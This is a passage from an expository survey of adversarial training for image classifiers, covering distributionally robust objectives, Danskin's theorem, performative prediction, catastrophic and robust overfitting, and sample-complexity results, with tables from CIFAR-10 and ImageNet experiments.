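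φ_γ(θ; x, y) = max_{x′} [ L(θ; x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂² ]

The average of φ_γ over D equals the highest value of "expected loss under Q minus γ times the average squared distance from D to Q", with Q free to be any distribution. The price and the budget are two views of one problem. If the attacker may spend at most ρ in average squared distance, the worst expected loss is

min_{γ ≥ 0} [ γρ + E_D[φ_γ] ]

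The four-point example confirms this for ρ = 1. The best γ is 1/4, at which the penalty for moving an input a distance of 2 is 4 × 1/4 = 1, equal to the attacker's gain from one more error. The three distant inputs then contribute nothing to E_D[φ_γ], and the near one contributes 0.25 × (1 − 0.0625) = 0.234. Adding γρ = 0.25 gives 48.4%, as in the table.

A large enough penalty makes the worst perturbation easy to find. Suppose the loss has upward curvature of at most M in every direction in input space. Subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of 2γ, so when 2γ exceeds M, the penalized loss curves downward everywhere and has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds. Sinha and colleagues proved that training then converges at the usual rate for ordinary learning, although their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The method needs networks built from smooth functions.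 The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not smooth at zero, and finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard.

Sinha and colleagues guarantee only small to moderate robustness, and *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this is optimistic for real networks. Nobody can compute M for a large network. It is simpler to bound how fast a network's output can change, but even those upper bounds are loose, reaching about a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. A penalty high enough to guarantee a single peak keeps x′ so close to x that the objective falls back to the ordinary risk. At useful penalties there are many peaks, and gradient ascent from each image may stop at a poor one.

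### Wasted movement

Their remedy uses a property that the attacker's best solution must have, even when nobody can find that solution. Suppose the attacker sends two images to two destinations, and swapping the destinations would shorten the total squared distance. The swap would produce the same perturbed data and do the same harm over a shorter distance, so the original assignment was not optimal. A map is cyclically monotone if no such swap, among any number of images, would shorten the total. When labels are fixed, the argument applies only to images with the same label, because a destination that fools the model about a cat may not fool it about a dog.

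Running gradient ascent separately from each point can break this rule. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the loss has two broad peaks, and ascents from (−1, 1) and (1, −1) end at (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances between the starting points and their destinations add up to 36.6. Swapping the destinations reduces that sum to 28.0 without changing the total loss.

The paper tests two repairs. Multi-start particle ascent runs gradient ascent on a batch of images, assigns each image the endpoint in the batch that is best for the attacker, and repeats. The other repair trains a second network to produce the perturbed images. The map this network computes is the gradient of a convex function, so it is automatically cyclically monotone. The table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers under perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.5, using AutoAttack, a standard suite of varied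 attacks. It also gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, the new test set that Recht and colleagues collected.

| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | 87.1% | not given |
| Hard limit, as in Mądry and colleagues | 90.1% | 50.3% | 80.3% | 659 s |
| Price, separate ascents | 90.1% | 48.9% | 80.3% | 1,320 s |
| Price, multi-start ascent | 91.4% | 54.5% | 82.2% | 3,612 s |
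| Price, gradient of a convex network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% | 4,037 s |

Both repairs beat the hard limit on all three accuracy measures, but they took five to six times as long to train. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from avoiding waste. Another method in the same comparison wasted seven times as much squared distance as separate ascents, yet scored 1.5 points higher under AutoAttack. Sharing endpoints also gives each image many more starting points, which would strengthen an attack even if waste did not matter.

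### Spreading the attack out

The attacks so far return one perturbation per image. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, worried that a model trained against one attack algorithm learns to resist that algorithm's habits and stays open to other attacks. They let the attacker choose a whole distribution p over the perturbation set for each image. On its own this changes nothing, because

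E_{δ ∼ p} [ L(θ; x + δ, y) ] ≤ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ; x + δ, y)

for every p, by the same averaging argument as in the second half of the equivalence proof. If one perturbation is worse than all others, the attacker's best distribution puts all its probability there, and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training again.

To prevent this collapse, Dong and colleagues add λH(p) to the attacker's objective, where the entropy H(p) is larger for more spread-out distributions. If p may take any form, the best choice gives each perturbation a probability density proportional to exp(L/λ), and the attacker's objective reaches

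λ log ∫_S exp( L(θ; x + δ, y)/λ ) dδ

This is a soft maximum. It approaches the largest loss as λ shrinks, and the attacker's distribution approaches a uniform one as λ grows. In practice, Dong and colleagues restrict p to simpler families of distributions. One family is defined by drawing Gaussian noise with a learned mean and spread for every pixel value, then squeezing the result into the permitted range.

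Over 100 test images, perturbed versions of the same image were on average 1.95 apart in ℓ2 distance when drawn from the learned distributions and 1.56 apart when produced by PGD from random starts. The two attacks were about equally strong. PGD was already producing varied perturbations, as Mądry and colleagues had found, although Dong and colleagues describe its results as concentrated. With the usual limit of 8/255, two uniformly random points in the permitted range would be about 1.42 apart, which is less than the PGD average.

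### Ignoring rare perturbations

A practical drawback of the soft maximum is that its parameter doesn't correspond to any stated level of robustness. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a parameter that does. The user chooses a distribution over the perturbation set, such as the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ. With the 0–1 loss, an example counts as an error only if the model errs on more than a share ρ of the perturbations. For other losses, the method replaces the maximum with the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. This is the median loss at ρ = ½, and at ρ = 0 it is the maximum, except that it ignores perturbations with total probability zero.

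Robey and colleagues report large benefits from letting a classifier fail on a small fraction of perturbations. In the high-dimensional settings they analyse, the best probabilistically robust classifier is as accurate on natural data as the best classifier of any kind. Learning such a classifier takes no more examples than ordinary learning, whereas full adversarial robustness can require arbitrarily many. On CIFAR-10, when they measured robustness to 99% of the points in an ℓ∞ ball, their algorithm beat every other method they tried by six percentage points.

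The earlier comparison of random and worst-case changes to a linear classifier suggests why the sacrifice needed for robustness falls so sharply. If all 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image have the same size w, a uniformly random perturbation changes the margin by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation εw√(3,072/3) = 32εw. The worst-case change is 3,072εw, or 96 standard deviations. With ρ = 1%, the model has to withstand only the margin reduction that random perturbations exceed 1% of the time. That reduction is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 2.4% of the worst case. Lowering the tolerance to one in a billion raises this to only about 6%.

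Probabilistic robustness is therefore much closer to robustness against random noise than to robustness against an attacker. It suits random disturbances, such as sensor noise, if the chosen distribution resembles them. An attacker who follows the gradient moves directly toward the rare perturbations that the tolerance leaves out.

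## How does training differ when the data move with the model?

Ordinary training can use the same stored images throughout. Adversarial training makes new perturbed images at every step, because those made against earlier parameters can be less effective against the current ones.

### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of natural images and their labels from the training set.
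2. Attack each image with PGD from a random starting point, holding the current parameters θ fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the perturbed images, holding the perturbations fixed.
4. Move θ a small distance against this gradient and discard the perturbed images.

With seven-step PGD, each update takes eight gradient computations (seven for the attack and one for the model), compared with one in ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed the original CIFAR-10 recipe at almost 83 hours on their hardware. PGD training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, the networks gave every image the same label, although they were accurate after ordinary training.

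Step 3 looks like a mistake. The perturbations depend on θ, yet the gradient treats them as constants.

### Danskin's theorem

A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s justifies step 3 under certain conditions. For one example (x, y), let V be the adversarial loss:

V(θ) = max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ; x + δ, y)

Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that L is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then V is differentiable at θ and

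∇V(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ; x + δ*, y)

where the right-hand side holds δ* fixed.

A small change in θ changes the loss at δ* and also moves δ* itself, but the move has no first-order effect on V. By an inequality from an earlier section, images made against another model θ′ never give θ a higher loss than images made against θ. If we hold θ fixed and vary θ′, the loss of θ on the images made against θ′ is therefore highest at θ′ = θ, and its slope there is zero if the peak is smooth.

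### Retraining on saved data

The theorem covers a small step, but a defender could instead attack a model once, save the perturbed data and train on them until the loss stops falling. In the earlier example with two Gaussian clouds, the attack on A = (1, 1) moves the centres to y(1, −1). The best classifier for two such clouds has weights proportional to the centre, so retraining yields B = (1, −1). The attack on B moves the centres to y(1, 1), and retraining yields A again. The defender alternates forever between A and B, which both have 50% adversarial accuracy, and never reaches the min-max solution C = (1, 0), which has 84.1%.

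We can see where this goes wrong by following the weights (1, s) from A to B:

| Second weight s | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data saved from A | 50.0% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 50.0% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

The worst perturbation of a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights. The saved data therefore stay correct until s reaches zero, but after that the defender can keep reducing the loss on them by moving s in the wrong direction. A defender who recomputes the attack after each small step avoids this, because training on the new attack pushes s back as soon as it passes zero. With cross-entropy and a step size of 0.1, s eventually oscillates within about 0.02 of zero.

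Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this cycle occurs more widely. They studied linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. They call a feature non-robust if its mean is at most ε in size, so that the attacker can cancel or reverse its relation to the label. If such a feature has a positive weight after one round of full retraining, its weight after the next is zero or negative, and a negative weight likewise becomes zero or positive. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge. The game still has an equilibrium, in which the classifier gives non-robust features zero weight. The defender can find such a classifier by substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the objective and minimising the result.

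### Ties between worst perturbations

Whether retraining leaves C unchanged depends on an arbitrary choice by the attacker. When attacking C, the attacker can shift the second coordinate by yt for any t between −1 and 1 and do the same harm. The centres are then y(1, t), and retraining yields (1, t), which equals C only if t = 0. For any other t, the next attack moves the centres to y(1, −1) or y(1, 1), and the cycle between A and B begins.

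The earlier convention that sign(0) = 0 gives t = 0, which keeps C stable only because the second coordinate has mean zero on natural data. If that mean were 0.5y, C would be stable only if the attacker moved the coordinate by exactly −0.5y, and the attacker would have no reason to prefer that move to any other.

The gradient formula can also fail when several perturbations tie for worst. Danskin's theorem then gives only the rate at which V changes in a direction h, which is the largest value of h · ∇_θ L(θ; x + δ, y) over the tied perturbations δ. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that a small step against the gradient at one of these perturbations can raise V, contrary to Mądry and colleagues' conclusion that such a step always lowers it.

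A lecture by Cevher (2023), *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives a counterexample. Let θ be a single number, let the loss be θδ, and let δ range from −1 to 1, so that the worst-case loss is V(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a worst-case perturbation. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step of 0.1 against it raises V from 0 to 0.1. The faulty proof showed that V rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink such as θ = 0, V can rise in both directions.

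This does limited harm when the loss is convex in θ. In that case, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains, the gradient at any worst perturbation is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches V from below. Subgradient steps of suitably shrinking size still converge to the minimum, even if some of them raise V. A neural network's loss is not convex in θ, and near-ties are probably common, because PGD finds many far-apart perturbations with almost equal losses.

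Latorre and colleagues tried combining several perturbations to find a direction that does lower V. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales internal values using the statistics of each batch). For networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training worked better, which they say current theory cannot explain. Cevher concludes that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

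### When deployment changes the data

Models can also change their data when nobody is attacking them. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying θ. Their decoupled performative risk separates the model that shapes the data from the model under evaluation:

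DPR(θ, θ′) = E_{z ∼ D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ′) ]

DPR(θ, θ′) is the loss of θ′ on the data that θ induces. The earlier table for A, B and C listed the same kind of score, but with accuracy instead of loss. A model θ is performatively optimal if it minimises DPR(θ, θ), its loss on the data it induces itself. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data θ induces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

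One of their examples shows that the stable and optimal values can differ. A feature X is +1 or −1, and an outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + (a + sθ)X and 0 otherwise, where s is the strength of the model's influence. The model predicts ½ + θX and is scored by squared error. Take a = s = 0.2. Each round of retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, which converges to the stable value θ = 0.25, with an expected loss of 0.1875. The optimal value is θ = ⅓, with a loss of 0.1833, because predictions further from ½ make the outcomes easier to predict. A learner that treats the data as fixed misses this optimum, because at θ = 0.25 the gradient on fixed data is zero, while the effect of θ on the data adds a slope of −0.1.

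In adversarial training, that further slope is zero under Danskin's conditions, because the attacker chooses the data to maximise the same loss that the defender minimises. It also follows that every stable model is optimal. If θ is stable and θ′ is any other model, then

R_adv(θ′) ≥ DPR(θ, θ′) ≥ DPR(θ, θ) = R_adv(θ)

The first inequality was used above to explain Danskin's theorem, and the second is the definition of stability. The converse can fail, since C is optimal but is stable only for some ways of breaking the tie.

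Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model when ρ = Kβ/α is below 1. K, the sensitivity of the data, is the most that D(θ) can move in 1-Wasserstein distance per unit change in θ. The loss must curve upward in θ by at least α, and β limits how fast its gradient changes. The Gaussian example has no finite K, because moving the second weight from just above zero to just below it shifts every point's second coordinate by 2.

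Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1, just outside this safe range. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with θ.

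*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the obstacle by letting the learner choose at random among several models. It uses algorithms with vanishing average regret, where regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. The uniform mixture of the models that such an algorithm produces approaches stability however the data respond, even when they jump. The average regret of the cycle between A and B does not vanish, because each model scores 50% on the data it faces, whereas C would have scored 84.1% throughout. Retraining on the data from both A and B, instead of only the latest data, gives C.

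Performative learners can also lack labels for some cases. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from the people it lends to. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the one reached with complete data as the parameter range allows. Assuming the worst about the missing labels, within known limits, keeps the model a bounded distance from the stable one. Adversarial training does not have this problem, because the defender can generate the perturbed images without deploying a model and reuse labels that are already known.

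### Attacks that are too weak

The defender's data are only as good as the attack, however. As *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out, Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack misses the exact maximum. The loss that training sees is then

loss under the attack = V(θ) − shortfall of the attack

and it can fall either because the model becomes more robust or because the attack becomes worse at finding errors. Mądry and colleagues offer a partial defence of PGD. If it finds the highest point within some smaller region of S, the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The loss may still rise elsewhere in S.

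A network trained against a one-step attack can still fail against a multi-step one. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on images altered by a single step of the full size, 8/255. It scored 90.3% on natural images, 95.1% on one-step images made against itself and 0.0% on images from seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was higher on the one-step images than on the natural ones, which could not happen under an exact worst-case attack. Researchers call this label leaking. The attack computes each perturbation from the true label, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

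Wong and colleagues found that a random starting point largely repairs one-step training. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Natural images | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
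| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

In both failures, almost every colour value moves by exactly 8/255. A step of 8/255 from the original image does this directly, while a step of 16/255 from anywhere in the permitted range overshoots the edge and is projected back to it. A step of 10/255 from a random start leaves changes of between 2/255 and 8/255. Wong and colleagues concluded that training examples need to span the whole perturbation set, not just its corners.

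They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops suddenly to zero, even on the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which this happened around the 13th pass through the data. At the same time, accuracy on images perturbed by the one-step attack jumped on both the training and test sets, so the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the particular images. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the failure to gradient masking, in which the network changes so that its gradient at the image no longer points towards harmful perturbations. In the equation above, the shortfall grows while V stays high.

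The repair does produce real robustness. For small networks trained on MNIST, Wong and colleagues used an exact solver in place of an attack, and certified 96.8% accuracy at ε = 0.1 after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. They took this and similar results to mean that defenders don't need strong attacks during training. Their CIFAR-10 results support a weaker conclusion, since PGD training was 4.6 points more robust. The defender also still needs PGD to detect a collapse. Stopping training at the first sign of collapse rescued the first network in the table, but its accuracy was only 38.9% under PGD and 71.1% on natural images. The problem was still current in June 2026, when *SORA* (2026) included plain one-step training as a baseline for judging whether other fast methods overcome it.

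### Which loss should the attacker maximise?

Even an attack that finds the exact maximum may be maximising the wrong objective. The defender wants few errors, but the 0–1 loss that counts them is a step function with no useful gradient, so attacker and defender both use cross-entropy instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound only for the defender. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, so minimising it limits errors, but an attacker can increase it without causing any.

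Suppose there are ten classes and an attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first reduces the true label's probability to 11% and leaves every other label at 10% or less, so the answer is still right even though the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the true label 49% and one wrong label 51%, which makes the answer wrong with a cross-entropy of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first and misses the error.

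Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker choose the permitted perturbation δ and wrong label j that maximise f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ), where f_j is the network's score for label j and y is the correct label. The maximum is positive exactly when some permitted perturbation makes a wrong label score highest. Their method, BETA, runs a separate attack towards each wrong label, nine per image on CIFAR-10, and keeps the best result. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the resulting images.

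With two classes, the objection disappears because cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls, so an attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses the same perturbation as one that minimises the margin. With more classes, the remedy has a theoretical drawback. The attacker no longer maximises the loss that the defender minimises, so the argument behind Danskin's theorem fails. An update that holds the perturbation fixed can then omit part of the gradient, as in performative prediction.

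Robey and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that the usual objective voids all guarantees. A model can misclassify an image only if it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, which makes the cross-entropy at least 0.69. If the exact maximum loss for an image is below 0.69, no permitted perturbation can fool the model. The objection matters for images whose maximum loss is higher, including the roughly half of CIFAR-10 test images that can be perturbed to fool even adversarially trained networks.

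In Robey and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the choice of objective made little difference to the best robustness reached during training. Under 40-step PGD, the best checkpoint from training with ten-step PGD scored 45.9%, and the best from training with ten-step BETA scored 45.2%. By the end of training, the PGD-trained network had fallen to 39.5%, while the BETA-trained one still scored 45.0%. They conclude that the wrong inner objective causes this late decline, known as robust overfitting.

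## Why do models that fit their adversarial training data fail on new adversarial data?

An adversarially trained network can resist nearly every attack on its training images and still fail on about half of new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set completely, even under attack, but had an adversarial accuracy of only 47% on test images. The difference is the robust generalisation gap:

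gap(θ) = R_adv(θ) − (1/n) Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The first term is the adversarial risk over D, and the second is the average adversarial loss on the n training examples. With the 0–1 loss, the gap is the adversarial error on new examples minus the adversarial error on training examples. Ordinary training has a much smaller gap. On CIFAR-10, Tian and Mao put the ordinary test error at about 4% and the adversarial test error at about 44% when the corresponding training error is close to zero.

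### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can, because the test error tends to keep falling or at least not to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this habit does real harm in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, lowering the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first reduction, the adversarial test error reached 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on the training images went on falling. They named this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

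| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Lowest adversarial test error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline shows up under the same attack that the network trained against.

Smoother learning-rate schedules made the learning curves smoother, but the decline was the same. Wider networks performed better both at their best point in training and at the end of training, but the gap between those two results remained.

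The decline had also distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for changes in the network's output under attack, had a reported adversarial error of 43.4%, which people considered a substantial advance on PGD training. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from plain PGD training with the same architecture and attack by keeping the best checkpoint from training. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its error rose to 50.6%.

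### A shortage of examples

Part of the gap may exist because robust learning needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that it does in a version of the two-cloud example with d coordinates. The clouds again have centres yμ, now with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector μ has length √d, so a typical coordinate of it is about 1 in size, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). They proved three things:

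- A single example is enough to learn a linear classifier with an ordinary error of at most 1%.
- For an ℓ∞ limit ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for an adversarial error of at most 1%.
- If μ is itself a random Gaussian vector and σ is a constant times d^(1/4), then with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected adversarial error of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically guessing.

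For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs more examples by a factor of about √d, up to a logarithm.

We can see where the factor comes from by taking d = 10,000, every coordinate of μ equal to 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The learner averages yᵢxᵢ over n examples and uses the result as its weights w, so each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation 5/√n. On a natural input, the margin y(w·x) averages about 10,000. With one example, the weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when summed over 10,000 coordinates. The margin's standard deviation is then about 2,550, so the margin is nearly always positive and accuracy exceeds 99.99%.

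The adversary prevents the noise from cancelling. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and noise inflates ‖w‖₁ to about 40,700. The attack therefore subtracts about 20,300 from a margin of 10,000, which makes almost every answer wrong. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise, so adversarial accuracy rises to about 57% with five examples and 99.6% with ten. With 100 times as many coordinates, and σ growing in proportion to d^(1/4), the learner would need about ten times as many examples.

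The lower bound holds for every learner because, after a few noisy examples, the best available estimate of μ still has small entries. An adversary who has seen the same examples can subtract y times that estimate from each new input without exceeding ε. A learner who knows only the training data then cannot tell the two classes apart. This attack uses one fixed perturbation per class and does not depend on the classifier. At least in this example, a large robust generalisation gap therefore does not require data that change with the model.

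The need for extra examples depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, with some flipped at random. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and also for robust learning at any ε below 1, because rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes the perturbation. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and networks trained on them reach about 90% adversarial accuracy, with a small gap between training and test. Adding a layer that thresholds the pixels reduced the number of MNIST examples needed but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

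In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026), Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, for any perturbation set, robustness increases the number of examples needed in the worst case over all distributions by at most a constant factor. This is compatible with the larger increase for the Gaussian clouds, because they are an unusually easy distribution for ordinary learning. Robust learning loses most of that advantage but is still no harder than the worst case. The worst-case bound is proportional to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers under study can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers this is about d, which is far more than √d.

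Their proof also suggests that the training method, as well as the data, can be a problem. Adversarial training tries to minimise the adversarial loss on the training set, and this can fail even when some classifier of the permitted kind is perfectly robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train many such minimisers on random subsets of the training set, including each example with probability ½, and combine their predictions by vote. If a perfectly robust classifier exists and we leave out each training example in turn, the number of left-out examples on which the vote fails is at most 60 times the VC dimension, however large the training set. Training a deep network on every subset of its data is infeasible, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave practical versions to future work.

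### Freezing the induced distribution

A shortage of examples can explain why a model does worse on new adversarial data than on its adversarial training data, but not why this gap widens as training continues on the same examples. The distribution D_t, induced by the parameters θ_t at checkpoint t, does change during training, and Tian and Mao asked whether it becomes harder to learn.

They ran PGD training and saved the network at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they perturbed every training and test image against the saved network. They then trained another network from a random start on the perturbed training images, using ordinary training with no further attacks, and measured its error on the perturbed test images. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

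| Dataset | Checkpoints | Earlier test error | Later test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 and 120 | 3.6% | 23.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 and 120 | 19% | 48.99% |
| Ten-class subset of ImageNet | 20 and 60 | 21.65% | 38.52% |

The first CIFAR-10 figure is about as low as the error of ordinary training on natural images. Perturbations that greatly harm the network they target can be almost harmless to a fresh network that trains on them, as they were when classifier B trained on the data made against A. By checkpoint 120, the perturbations were no longer almost harmless to fresh networks. In all three cases, the rise in the fresh networks' error coincided with the onset of robust overfitting. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, their error stayed low throughout. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, reduced both the robust generalisation gap and the fresh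 networks' error on CIFAR-10, and weaker weight decay increased both.

To explain the rise, Tian and Mao define the local dispersion of the attack. Let Q_t(v) be the image that PGD returns when it starts at v, attacks θ_t and stays within ε of x. Draw two starting points, x + ρ and x + ρ′, independently and uniformly from the permitted range. The local dispersion is

γ_t(x, y) = E_{ρ, ρ′} ‖Q_t(x + ρ) − Q_t(x + ρ′)‖₂²

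The dispersion of adversarial perturbations is small if attacks that start from nearby images end in nearly the same place. A perturbed test image should then lie close to the perturbed version of a similar training image, and a model that fits the perturbed training image should also do well on the test image. During training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the dispersion grew. The perturbations became smaller over the same period, but their directions spread out.

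Their theorem turns this intuition into a bound. For a function f that gives a model's loss on each example, and m examples from D_t, the difference between the average of f on the sample and its average over D_t is, with probability at least 1 − τ, at most

(2β/√m) √E[γ_t] + 2β√d ε/√m + (2B/√m) (√(½ log(1/τ)) + 1)

The theorem assumes that f changes by at most β per unit of ℓ2 distance in the input and never exceeds B. It also assumes that natural data are generated by drawing an input whose true label stays the same under every perturbation up to ε, then adding uniform noise of up to ε. The expectation of γ_t is over the inputs before the noise is added.

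The bound gives less support than it seems to because, as stated, it applies only to a function f chosen before sampling. The theorem therefore does not cover a network trained on the sample. For the functions it does cover, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, already gives a bound smaller than the third term alone, so including the dispersion does not improve the bound.

The remaining evidence is a set of curves that rise together, and Tian and Mao call the relation a correlation. They did not vary the dispersion alone, since changing the weight decay changes the whole network. Overfitting could instead cause the dispersion. Tian and Mao conjecture that as the network memorises its perturbed training images, its decision boundary becomes more intricate, which scatters the later perturbations.

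Another weakness of the design is that the saved network had trained on the training images but not on the test images. Once it has memorised the training images, attacks on them may produce different kinds of perturbation from attacks on test images. The fresh network would then face a shift between its training and test data, which would raise its error even if D_t were no harder to learn. Training the fresh network on perturbed versions of new natural images would remove this problem.

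### Sharp minima and noisy labels

Another explanation is that the adversarial loss rises steeply around the final parameters, in what researchers call a sharp minimum. The parameters that suit the training images are never exactly the best ones for test images, and at a sharp minimum this small mismatch greatly increases the loss on test images. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured steepness by changing each layer's weights at random, by up to a fixed fraction of the layer's size, and recomputing the attack for the changed network. The loss surface became steeper as robust overfitting set in, and training methods that gave more robust networks generally ended in flatter places. This evidence is again a correlation. Training against harmful changes to the weights does reduce robust overfitting, which is better evidence,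 but steepness doesn't explain what in the data leads the network to a sharp minimum.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute this failure to noise in the labels. A perturbed picture of a cat may be slightly more ambiguous than the original, but in training it is still labelled "cat" with 100% probability. If the right probability has fallen to 90% on every such image, the effect is like mislabelling a tenth of them. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove a lower bound on this noise that, for small perturbations, grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images.

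They tested the idea on fixed data, much as Tian and Mao did later. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once to attack an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on those images with ordinary training. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. Networks trained on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise of size 80/255, did not overfit, although the noise raised the test error to a similar level. Overfitting therefore doesn't require the data to keep changing during training, but it does seem to require perturbations aimed at a model.

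The label-noise explanation also implies that test error should eventually fall again, as it does in ordinary training on mislabelled data. Dong, Liu and Shang saw this in a fairly large network after about 1,000 passes through the data, far more than usual. Rice and colleagues had concluded from shorter runs that robust overfitting was a separate phenomenon.

### Hard examples or easy ones?

Two groups traced the problem to individual examples and reached opposite conclusions. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that networks overfit when they memorise hard examples, those with a high adversarial loss, because complete certainty is the wrong target for an image near a decision boundary. They found that largely the same examples were hard for separately trained networks. To discourage certainty on these examples, they penalised the network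 for departing from a running average of its earlier predictions. Under ten-step PGD, the accuracy of plain adversarial training fell from 52.6% at its best to 44.9% at the end of training. With the penalty, it fell from 55.8% to 54.8%.

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed examples from training to find which ones cause robust overfitting. The overfitting persisted when they removed high-loss examples starting around the 100th pass through the data, but disappeared when they removed low-loss examples from the beginning. They concluded that some low-loss examples cause the problem.

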